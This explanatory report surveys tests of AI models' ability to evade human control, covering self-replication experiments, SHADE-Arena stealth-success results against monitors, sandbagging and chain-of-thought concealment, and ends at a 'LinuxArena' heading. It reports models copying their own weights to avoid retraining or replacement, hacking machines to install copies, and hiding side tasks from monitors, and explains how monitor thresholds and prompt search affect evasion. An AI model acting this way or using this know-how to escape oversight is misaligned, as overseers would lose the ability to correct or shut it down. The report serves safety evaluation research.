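# Trends in AI models' ability to evade human control, and what they show about loss-of-control risk

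## What is tracked and why it bears on loss of control

AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean a situation in which AI systems act outside effective human control and regaining control is very hard or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener raised the possibility in the early decades of computing, but attempts to measure anything about it are recent. Since 2023, AI developers, government institutes and independent evaluators have tested successive leading models for control-relevant capabilities, which are abilities that a model would need to escape or undermine human control, or that would help it do so. Examples include copying itself to another computer and acting without a supervisor noticing. Developers and governments use the scores when they judge how dangerous the next model might be.

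### Loss of control and why nobody can measure it directly

Published definitions of loss of control share a core idea but differ in their details. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, requires that regaining control be "either extremely costly or impossible". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) requires that there be no clear path to regaining it. Other writers refer to lost oversight, to systems that actively undermine control, or to "scheming", which usually means covertly pursuing goals that the developers did not intend. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) collects these usages and objects that much of the literature never explains what control is. It also argues that enough disruption could cause people to lose control without any AI system gaining it.

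Test scores bear on only some of the ways people could lose control of AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own control weakens. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Tests of a model's ability to evade control concern the active kind, so even years of flat scores would not reduce the risk of the passive kind.

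Experts disagree widely about how likely active loss of control is. Some think outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. Others hold that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Both sceptical arguments depend on what models or monitors can do, so tests can at least challenge them.

Evaluators cannot observe loss of control itself in tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* that it is fully observable only afterwards, when nobody can reliably contain the system or shut it down and the time for prevention may have passed. There is no record of past cases from which to compute a frequency, and nobody can responsibly stage a real one. Evaluators therefore ask what would have to be true for control to fail, and measure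 the conditions they can test.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: the system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them harmfully, and people deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the surrounding systems are and on what the model can access and has permission to do. The same model can create new machines for itself when it runs as an agent with access to cloud computing, but not when it runs as a customer-service chatbot.

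Huang and colleagues divide the matter differently, borrowing from theories of why people commit crimes. Their three factors are misaligned motive (M), harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E), and they multiply the three into one score:

LoC score = M × C × E

Multiplying the three factors assumes that risk requires all of them together. Suppose, for illustration, that each factor runs from 0 to 1. If M and E are both 0.1, doubling capability from 0.4 to 0.8 raises the product from 0.004 to 0.008. If M and E are both 0.5, the same doubling raises it from 0.1 to 0.2. The product doubles in both cases, but the absolute increase is 25 times larger in the second. Whether risk combines this way is an open question, but the example shows why a capability score alone cannot determine the level of risk.

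### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a model can do. A propensity is how often it does the thing when nobody has instructed it to.

A tester might give a model a routine programming job and tell it to change a particular setting and hide the change from the person reviewing the work. If the reviewer misses the change, the tester has learned that the model can hide that kind of action from that reviewer. If the tester assigns the same job without the extra instruction, and the model still changes the setting and leaves it out of its summary, the tester has learned something about the model's propensity to hide actions. The hidden action may be the same in both cases, but only the second gives any reason to think the model would hide things in ordinary use.

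Most of the scores that evaluators track from model to model measure capability. A practical reason is that capability tests tell the model to attempt the task, so every run in which it complies yields information. Tests of propensity, meaning what a model does unprompted, can miss rare behaviour. If a model took a harmful step once in 10,000 runs, a test of 100 runs would find nothing about 99% of the time, yet a million runs in deployment would produce about 100 cases. A propensity test that finds nothing therefore sets only a loose upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs, and that limit depends on the number of runs and on how closely the test resembles real use.

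The two quantities are also less independent than their definitions suggest. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that someone could design or instruct a system to undermine control, out of malice or because they believe humans should have less control. The motive then comes from the person, so only the system's lack of ability and the safeguards around it would hold it back. Capability scores therefore matter in this scenario even for a model that never misbehaves without being asked to.

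The name of a test can make it unclear whether the test measures capability or propensity. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for instance, describes self-replication as models creating copies of themselves without an explicit prompt to do so, which is a propensity. But the success rates the institute tracks under that name measure capability, because they record whether models can carry out simplified versions of the steps.

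### Models, agents and monitors

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A model generation is one step in the series of such models, usually a developer's new release, though the boundaries are loose because developers also release intermediate versions. When developers release a model, they commonly publish a system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is a typical early example. Its section on model autonomy covers tasks related to acquiring resources, self-improvement and self-exfiltration. Self-exfiltration means a model copying its own weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, out of the developer's systems. In one task, the model had access to a cloud account and had to get an open-source language model running there.

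Tasks like that one require an agent, a model that works through many steps and uses tools, for instance to run programs or browse the web, while a plain chatbot only answers. Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with software, often called a scaffold. In a test, the scaffold is part of the harness, which includes all the software, tools, limits and scoring rules that evaluators use to test the model. Evaluators also try to bring out the model's best performance through prompting, extra training, better tools or a larger computing budget. This is called elicitation, and a low score can result from weak elicitation as well as from a weak model.

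Many recent models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text helps the model keep track of a long problem, and people can inspect it. A monitor is a model or person that reviews an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. Some monitors also read the agent's chain of thought. Human reviewers cannot read everything that thousands of agents produce, so developers increasingly have another model review it first.

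### The five abilities

Evaluators have tested AI models for many things that might matter to loss of control. Five abilities recur in the tests that focus on evading human control, and each would help a model with a different step of doing so.

| Ability | What a test measures | The step it would serve |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Whether a model can obtain resources, set up working copies of itself and keep them running without human help | Copies on outside machines would go on running after the developer had switched off the original. |
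| Covert action under monitoring | Whether an agent can complete a task that its instructions tell it to hide, without the monitor flagging it | An agent could weaken a safeguard or prepare an escape before anyone stepped in. |
| Situational awareness | Whether a model can work out what it is, where it is running and who is watching | A model could behave well under observation and differently elsewhere. |
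| Sandbagging | Whether a model can underperform on a test on purpose | A falsely low score could lead a developer to release a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. |
| Control over visible reasoning | Whether a model can shape its chain of thought, for example by leaving a subject out of it | A monitor that reads the reasoning would find no trace of the plan. |

Researchers usually measure covert action by the stealth success rate, the share of attempts in which an agent completes an instructed covert task without the monitor flagging it. An attempt that goes unflagged because the agent failed at the task does not count as a success.

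Replication and covert action would change the world directly, while situational awareness, sandbagging and control over the chain of thought matter largely because they affect what people believe about the model. Situational awareness includes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which could let it sandbag selectively. If the model could also control its chain of thought, testers would lose a common way to notice. A rise in any of these three abilities is therefore both a warning and a reason to trust the other scores less. Huang and colleagues reflect this in their scheme by placing situational awareness and sandbagging under monitoring evasion, and general autonomy under harm-enabling capability.

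According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system would probably have to combine several of these abilities to evade human control, in sequence, over long periods and in real environments. The five tracked here are a selection that leans towards abilities evaluators can turn into a repeatable task. The *International AI Safety Report* also lists persuasion and the ability to infer what people believe, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes shutdown resistance and agents' ability to improve their own scaffolds among the precursors to track.

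### One result and a series

A test result describes one version of a model, in one harness, on one set of tasks. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, early access to GPT-4 to test it for autonomous replication. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cautions that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final version of the model, with ARC doing its own fine-tuning (further training aimed at the task).

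A series consists of scores on one test, or one family of tests, for successive models. It can show the direction and pace of change, which a single result cannot, and it can give warning while every score is still low. But the scores are comparable only if the tasks, harness and scoring stay much the same. ARC tested GPT-4's ability to replicate itself in 2023, in what OpenAI called preliminary experiments. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI reported 100 replication trials on a stated set of tasks. A trend line through the two results would reflect the change of test as well as the change of model.

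Series also differ in whose models they follow. Some track one developer's releases, while the UK AI Security Institute plots the best score any model had reached by each date. The institute usually repeats each task ten times per model. Its plots show the best performance to date, but the line can never fall, so it hides models that did worse than their predecessors. The institute warns against treating its trends as a forecast.

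### How the measurements developed

Discussions of this topic usually start with the replication test of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in March 2023. ARC placed the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) explains that full replication would have meant acquiring money, renting servers and starting new copies on them. The same paper notes that ARC's fuller account shows heavy human scaffolding around the model, so the test fell short of an autonomous attempt.

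In October 2024 Anthropic published its first sabotage evaluations, which shifted the focus from escape to deception. They tested whether a model could mislead the people relying on it, insert faults into code, hide its abilities from testers or undermine an oversight system. Two larger sets of tests followed in 2025. The UK AI Security Institute released RepliBench, which breaks replication into its component skills, and Google DeepMind published tests of stealth and situational awareness. Because the tasks were fixed, evaluators could run the same tests on each new model.

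The institute's trends report of December 2025 tracked results of this kind over time. It drew on two years of testing and more than 30 frontier systems, and included a chapter on loss of control. By then METR, the evaluation organisation that grew out of ARC's testing team, aimed to produce the first comprehensive assessments of near-term loss-of-control risk across the whole industry, a plan it announced in its *Progress Report* (2025). METR's cross-company assessment followed in 2026. Huang and colleagues say that this assessment and a risk report from Anthropic both frame the danger in terms of means, motive and opportunity.

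Over three years, the work moved from testing whether one model could perform one feat to assessing how much danger a whole industry's models pose. The scores now have to support much broader conclusions. Developers use them to argue that a model is safe because it cannot do something the harm requires (an inability argument). They also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability fixed in advance at which they must reassess the risk or add safeguards. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found it hard to say at what level a model becomes likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. It also judged the evidence insufficient to determine how present abilities and propensities would scale into loss of control.

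A higher score on a test of a model's ability to evade human control is evidence of growing risk only to the extent that the score would be more likely if the risk were growing than if it weren't. This comparison, called a likelihood ratio, depends on what the test measures, how the evaluators ran it, and what else could have raised the score.

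## Replication: from single steps to working copies

Scores on replication tests have risen steeply since 2023. Most of these scores are for single steps, such as renting a server or installing a model on it, but a real attempt would need every step to work in one run. Two experiments from 2026 tested agents on longer parts of the process and showed how far the score on a step can differ from the chance of producing a working copy.

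### What RepliBench measures

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* works backwards from an agent spreading across the internet without human help to everything that would have to go right for that to happen. It adapts fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace how a system could fail, and groups these requirements into four domains.

| Domain | What the agent would have to do | An example from the tests |
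|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Copy a set of model weights to another server past security measures of varying strength |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire the money or computing power to run copies | Open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Deploy a copy that can then carry out the same task |
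| Persistence | Keep access to those machines and stay outside human control for long periods | Build a system for directing a network of machines, to a fixed specification |

The designers kept dividing each domain until they had tasks an agent could attempt. This produced 20 evaluations, also called task families, containing 65 individual tasks (a caption in the same article gives 86). The agents work in a sandbox, a sealed computing environment, and where possible use simulated payment processors and cloud providers instead of real ones.

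The institute scores the tasks by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. This is a lenient measure, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of its attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. In the first round of tests, which covered seven frontier models, the best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when tested on the hardest variants.

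Generous scoring suits these tests because they are meant to support arguments that a model cannot replicate. If a model fails any of these tasks even with many chances, it probably cannot replicate. The UK AI Security Institute does not claim that a model which passes every task could replicate, so a low score is better evidence of safety than a high score is of danger.

Even a low score doesn't prove that a model can't replicate. The fault tree may not cover every route to replication. For example, an agent that can't get past a bank's identity check might not need an account if it can break into somebody else's computer. Some models also scored low for reasons other than inability. The institute saw models claim to have finished a task without taking any action, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip steps that seemed ethically dubious.

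### The series from 2023 to 2025

The UK AI Security Institute has published results over time for 11 of the 20 evaluations, chosen from across the four domains. In early 2023 the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%. The institute plots only the best score to date, but that alone could not produce a rise this large.

The series in the institute's report ends there. The 60% is an average over tasks that vary widely in difficulty. In the third quarter of 2025, the five top-scoring models did best at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep their access. The first round of tests had shown much the same pattern. Models handled cloud providers' websites, chose machines of a suitable size and moved cryptocurrency, all through well-defined interfaces. They had some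 success at persuading simulated people to give them money, but failed completely at the identity check that a financial service would require. The institute expected that failure to be short-lived because image generators had improved since it ran the tests.

Its overall judgement at the end of 2025 was that models were unlikely to replicate successfully in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several actions in sequence undetected.

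### Why an average can hide a bottleneck

Take an agent that succeeds at four stages of replication 90%, 90%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its average is 57.5%. If success at one stage has no bearing on success at another, the chance of getting through all four is the product of the rates:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.049

The agent would produce a working copy in about 5% of attempts. Another agent that succeeded 57.5% of the time at every stage would have the same average success rate across stages, but would produce one in about 11% of attempts.

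The average is also a poor guide to progress. Raising both of the 90% stages to 100% increases the average by five points but the product only from 4.9% to 6%. Raising the weakest stage from 20% to 40% increases the average by the same five points and doubles the product to 9.7%. The average can therefore rise for years as models get better at stages they could already do, and then a small further rise, from progress on the weakest stage, can come with a large jump in the chance of a complete run.

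Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that the stages are independent, and in practice they often aren't. Retries make the biggest difference. If the agent can try each stage up to ten times, a 20% success rate rises to 89% and a 30% rate to 97%, and the chance of completing the sequence rises from 5% to about 87%. Ten fresh starts would yield at least one success only 39% of the time, so an agent benefits greatly from being able to repair a failed step and continue. But retries only help when failures are random. If the 20% rate means that the model always succeeds on one kind of server in five and never on the other four, ten more tries on the same server change nothing. Outside a test, a failed attempt may also alert a defender.

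A skill that several stages share has a similar effect. If every run that succeeds at the hardest stage would also succeed at the others, the agent completes the whole sequence 20% of the time, which is the highest rate possible without retries. Dependence between stages can also push the rate below 5%, because a long run fills up the context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once) and sloppy work at an early stage can spoil a later one. Separate tests of each stage cannot show which of these effects is larger, so researchers have to run the whole sequence.

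### Palisade's test of the whole sequence

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), published through Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, reports a simplified test of self-replication. In each run, an agent on one machine received a single instruction to break into a second machine and set up a working model and its scaffold there, with no further help. The second machine ran a web application with one deliberate weakness. The researchers recorded eight milestones, four for the break-in and four for the copying, and counted a run as successful when the new copy answered requests.

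They tested three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, since the 95% intervals are about 2% to 18% for the older model and about 65% to 90% for the newer one. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded in none of its 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in none of its 85, but GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36. All these figures exclude runs in which the model refused, which is the right choice for measuring capability but can raise the success rate. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of 82 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 33% to 15%.

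All three Anthropic models broke into the target in nearly every run, so the gains came in the copying. Opus 4 mostly failed to transfer the weights, while Opus 4.5 transferred them but seldom got the copy to answer. Each stage rate in the table below counts only the runs that had reached that stage, so multiplying the eight rates gives the final result without assuming the stages are independent.

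| Model | Transferred the weights | Started the copy | Copy answered | Mean of all eight stage rates | Runs ending in a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 23% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86% | 81% | 23% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97% | 85% | 97% | 81% |

From Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, the mean stage rate rose by 8 or 9 points, and the share of runs ending in a working copy rose by 10 points. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the mean stage rate rose by 11 points, and the share of runs ending in a working copy rose by 65 points. The mean rose steadily, so anyone tracking it alone would have missed the sharp increase in working copies.

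The researchers also tested four of Alibaba's open-weight models, which anyone can download. The largest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, copied itself in 19% of the runs it did not refuse. The much smaller Qwen3.6-27B did so in 33%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never succeeded, while its successor of the same size did in 13% of runs. Unlike the Claude and GPT models, the Qwen models handed the copying to a second agent to avoid exhausting the context window, so comparing the two groups is less reliable than comparing successive releases of the same family. The handover was a weak point. The largest Qwen model gained full control of the target in 64% of runs, but the second agent found the files it was supposed to copy in only 26%. When an agent failed after the handover without refusing, the usual cause was an overfull context window or a transfer that timed out.

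A copy could also make further copies. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single initial instruction. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. In separate tests, copies of the largest Qwen model produced another working copy in 9% of runs at the second link of the chain and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. For copies to multiply, each must produce more than one successor on average before someone removes it. That takes about 17 attempts at a 6% success rate and two at 81%.

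Critics objected that the targets were too easy to attack. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and expected a less frightening outcome in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their targets had a single, easily exploited flaw, no defensive layers, and login details stored where a real application would rarely keep them. The agents also knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, which they did not test. The 81% figure therefore leaves out at least one step that replication outside the laboratory would require.

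The size of the weights is another obstacle. The largest Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, and moving them within an hour requires a sustained connection of roughly 260 megabits per second. The copy then occupies the target's graphics processors. Air and colleagues respond that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI models, and that making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes while the median company takes 10 days to detect an intruder. The first point is fair, because such transfers are normal on the machines worth attacking. The 10-day figure is weaker support because it covers all kinds of intrusions, few of which involve moving so much data and then keeping expensive processors busy.

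The comparison between releases still holds, because every Claude and GPT model faced the same soft targets. Casanova-Mazet, an outside commentator in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, agreed and called the trajectory the part that was "genuinely new". The experiment is good evidence that models' ability to complete long technical jobs improved fast in under a year, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on a defended network.

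### Earlier claims of self-replication

In December 2024, before Palisade's announcement, researchers at Fudan University in China posted a preprint claiming that two open-weight models had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, Meta's Llama31-70B-Instruct made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct did so in nine of ten. Press reports in early 2025 spread the claim widely, although other scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

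BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* objected that the models had only followed orders and could not have succeeded without the tools the researchers gave them. The models did only follow orders, but that limits what the experiment shows about their propensity to replicate, not their capability, which is what it tested. Ten trials is also a small sample, and five successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 24% to 76%.

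The result's main limitation is that it covered only a small part of replication. As Air and colleagues point out, earlier demonstrations gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. In one from 2025, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 70% of trials with that access. This explains how a model from 2024 could score 90% at "self-replication" when the far stronger Opus 4 scored 6% in Palisade's test, and when the UK institute found in 2025 that no model could perform every component. The researchers used the same word for tasks of very different length. Plotting the three results on one line would wrongly show the ability collapsing and then recovering.

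### Small models on cheap devices

Palisade's copies needed servers with powerful graphics processors, which relatively few machines on the internet have. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether a smaller model could do without such processors. Both work on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI models. They considered internet-connected household devices such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes, which are plentiful and often poorly secured.

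Separate experiments tested parts of the process. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters (individual weights) had to get a model running on unfamiliar hardware, and succeeded on 8 of 9 types. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* identifies the model as Qwen3.5-9B and lists the hardware, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to Apple computers and datacenter chips. Conventional malware has to carry instructions for each kind of device it will encounter, so a program that can work out how to run on a new one would be a real change.

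In another experiment, the team bought 15 television boxes at about $55 each and spread a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The model ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that speed, an agent that needed 100,000 tokens to finish a job would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to need days to double its numbers.

The third experiment tested whether a model could spread between eight emulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 744 billion parameters, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on such devices. According to Tom's Hardware, it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device it reached. The researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success because they left the devices open,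 with no password or other check.

The study showed that a small model can set up a model on new hardware and that a very large one can direct the spread, but no small model spread itself. Models of 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them, which is the bottleneck problem again. Adrian Saxton's *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (2026), which describes the work, quotes the researchers as saying, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

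In Palisade's May test, Qwen3.6-27B did copy itself despite having fewer than 30 billion parameters, but conditions were more favourable than in Anthropic's test. It did so on a datacenter processor, with a second agent to help, and usually over a single link. Anthropic's test had more links and much less familiar machines. Small models could already replicate under favourable conditions in 2026, so it is more useful to track how favourable the conditions must be than whether replication has "happened".

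Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models, if they keep improving at their historical rate, will match GLM-5.2's level on these simplified tests by the end of 2026, and that small replicators may be possible soon after. Some news reports overstated this. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, carrying a Reuters story, said small models could replicate autonomously by the end of the year, which is a harder milestone than matching a score on open, emulated devices. In November 2026, La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) still described the danger as theoretical, because the models able to do the whole job remained too big for the devices. The forecast was still unresolved then, with weeks left before its deadline.

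If small models do reach that level, the outcome will depend on how fast people clean up infected devices. La Nouvelle Tribune reports that Kimwolf, a network of hijacked devices, infected more than two million machines, most of them television boxes, so there are many weak targets. It also reports that against Mirai, an older network of the same kind, internet providers that quarantined infected customers cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when customers received no notice. If the cleanup rate is constant, infections halve about every four days with quarantine and every seven without notice. A replicator that doubled every two days would therefore keep spreading in both cases, while one that doubled every five days would shrink under quarantine.

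### Copying a public model and stealing a guarded one

In Palisade's experiment, the Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models did not, because their weights are on their developers' servers, which an agent running through a paid API can't access. They installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. Sometimes they downloaded it from a public website without being prompted to, and Opus 4.6 did this most often. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it installs another developer's model. To replicate itself, Opus 4.6 would also have to get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems. If it had a 1% chance of doing that, multiplying by the 81% would put its chance of replicating itself below 1%.

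Self-exfiltration tests address that missing step. Some measure capability. In RepliBench's weight tasks, for example, an agent must take a set of weights past simulated defences, and in 2025 models still struggled against the more realistic ones. Other tests measure propensity and make the weights easy to take. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents implying that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Given the opportunity, the model copied out its weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition. They also cite work by Alexander Meinke and colleagues in which models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they would be replaced. The UK institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at replication by the end of 2025. Results like Greenblatt's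 suggest that some models would take their weights in particular circumstances, but they don't show whether a model could defeat the security around a real developer's servers.

The UK institute's series includes tasks on obtaining weights, but it averages them with tasks on money, installation and persistence, and the defences are simulated. The rise in its scores is therefore mainly evidence that AI models are getting better at setting up some model on new machines and keeping it running there. Those skills are most of what replicating an open-weight model requires, since anyone can download the weights. Replicating a guarded model also requires getting past the developer's security, which might be the hardest part.

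A model that cannot copy its own guarded weights could still run copies of an open-weight model outside human control, but those copies would have only the weaker model's abilities. How much protection this offers depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Using outside data, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the lag was four to eight months at the end of 2025.

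## Covert action under monitoring

To take its own weights from a developer's servers, an agent would have to act while a monitor reviewed its work. The usual measure of this ability, the stealth success rate, has not risen steadily as models have improved. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the model the most capable it had trained. But the model's stealth success rate was near zero on a test where the older Claude Mythos Preview had reached 4–5%.

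### How evaluators score a covert attempt

Most of the published results come from SHADE-Arena, a set of tests that Kutasov and colleagues released in 2025. In each test, an agent is told to complete an ordinary multi-step job and a harmful side task without looking suspicious. A monitor, which in Anthropic's tests is another Claude model, then reads the record of the run and gives it a suspicion score. The run counts as a stealth success if the agent completed the side task and the score is below a fixed threshold.

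The threshold for flagging a run matters as much as the choice of monitor. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a monitor set to flag about 1% of runs in which the agent had no side task. A stricter setting would catch more covert runs but also raise more false alarms. Even at 1%, a company whose agents completed 100,000 honest runs a day would have about 1,000 false alarms to check daily.

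Anthropic runs the test in two main versions. In one, the monitor can read the agent's reasoning, as it can in Anthropic's own deployments. In the other, the agent has a hidden scratchpad, so the monitor can read only the agent's visible outputs. Anthropic treats the second version as a rough upper bound on what the model could do.

The 2026 results for Mythos 5 and later models are averages over 24 equally weighted tasks, so a model that always succeeded on one task and never on the other 23 would score 4.2%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 notes that stealth successes cluster in a small number of tasks, so a rate of 4–5% may reflect one or two blind spots in the monitor more than a general ability to hide.

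### Splitting the rate into two factors

A stealth success requires two things, and the rate is the product of their probabilities:

stealth success rate = P(completes the side task) × P(unflagged, given completion)

The first factor depends on the agent's technical skill and whether it refuses the task. The second depends on how well the agent hides its work and how good the monitor is.

Very different agents can complete the side task undetected at the same rate. One agent might complete it in 80% of runs and go unflagged in 5% of those, while another completes it in 20% of runs and goes unflagged in 20% of those. Both succeed undetected in 4% of runs. The first agent is more worrying if the monitor fails or someone switches it off, because it would then succeed four times as often.

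The stealth success rate can also fall while an agent gets better at the harmful task. Suppose a model completes the side task in 40% of runs and its successor does so in 80%, but the monitor misses 10% of the first model's completed attempts and only 2% of the second's. The stealth success rate, which is the completion rate multiplied by the miss rate, drops from 4% to 1.6% even though the completion rate doubles. A developer that published only the stealth success rate would hide that increase.

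### The SHADE-Arena series

The table gives the results for six models in order of release, as Anthropic first reported them unless marked otherwise.

| Model | Monitor | Stealth success, reasoning visible | Stealth success, reasoning hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 7.7% | Not reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4–5% | 15.5% (reported with Mythos 5) |
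| Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Near zero | 14.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Not stated with the result | 4–5% | Plotted without a number |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16–17% | About 25% |

The columns do not form a trend, because Anthropic changed the monitor and the agent's instructions between tests. Opus 4.6 scored 18% against the older monitor, but between 0% and 3% when Anthropic retested it against the stronger monitor introduced with Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's own score rose in later tests. In its own card, it scored 4–5%, the highest rate of any model there. Opus 5 also scored 4–5% in the July card, but Anthropic described this as "well below" Mythos Preview, whose new score it plotted without stating the number. By September, Mythos Preview scored 16–17%, after Anthropic had searched for the instructions that produced each model's highest rate.

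Comparisons between models in the same card are safer. With reasoning visible, Opus 4.5 outscored its predecessors, Opus 4.6 outscored Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview outscored Opus 4.6. No newer Claude model in these cards has clearly beaten Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 and Opus 5 scored lower, and Mythos 5.1 matched it with reasoning visible but scored slightly lower with reasoning hidden. These results suggest that the ability rose until Mythos Preview and then levelled off, even though general capability kept rising.

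### Why a newer model can score below an older one

The low score of Mythos 5 is the clearest case, because Anthropic used the same set-up for it as for Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 attempted the side task in nearly every run and was the only model that never refused when it could reason at length, so unwillingness does not explain its score. The monitor caught Mythos 5 because the model mentioned the side task in text the monitor could read, although its instructions warned it not to. When the monitor could not read the reasoning, the gap between the two models almost disappeared, with Mythos 5 scoring 14.4% and Mythos Preview 15.5%.

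So the fall was in the second factor, the chance of going unflagged, and it came from how the model reasons, not from a lack of skill at the task. More reasoning can have the same effect on a single model. In the tests for Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 attempted the side task more often when they could think for longer, in over 90% of runs at the maximum setting. But they also mentioned the task on nearly every attempt, and Opus 4.6's stealth success rate fell to zero.

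A model's weakness at evading monitors may not last. Anthropic used an automated search to find better instructions for Mythos 5, which raised its success rate from near zero to 9.2%. The rate rose because the monitor caught the model less often, not because the model attempted the side task more. Anthropic concluded that the original score had underestimated the model's ability, though even the improved rate did not clearly exceed Mythos Preview's.

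It is still reasonable to give the original score some weight. Nobody optimises an agent's instructions for stealth in ordinary use, so a model that reveals its covert actions by default is easier to supervise than one that doesn't. The low score supports confidence in the current monitor reading the current model's reasoning, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if somebody prompted it for concealment or if later training changed how it reasons.

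A model can also score low because it refuses the side task, but refusals did not lower Mythos Preview's stealth success rate relative to the other models. It refused some tasks involving weapons, data theft and disabling monitoring more often than they did, but Anthropic found that no model achieved a stealth success on any task Mythos Preview refused.

Whether Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 does better depends on the setting. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 gives results for both models against the same monitor. With extended thinking (reasoning at length before acting) and the reasoning visible, Opus 4.6 did better, and it mentioned the side task in 26% of runs, compared with 74% for Opus 4.5. With extended thinking off, Opus 4.6 did worse, scoring 16% compared with 26% for Opus 4.5 and 23% for Sonnet 4.5. With a hidden scratchpad, the two Opus models did about equally well. Anthropic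 ruled out refusals as the reason for the 16% and thought sandbagging very unlikely, but offered no other explanation.

Anthropic concluded that the risk of successful sabotage had not increased, because Opus 4.6 had not improved in whichever of the two main settings produced the higher rates. That reasoning holds if an agent can choose its own setting. If the operator chooses, the relevant rate is the one for the setting in use, and with extended thinking on, Opus 4.6 was the harder model to catch.

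### LinuxArena

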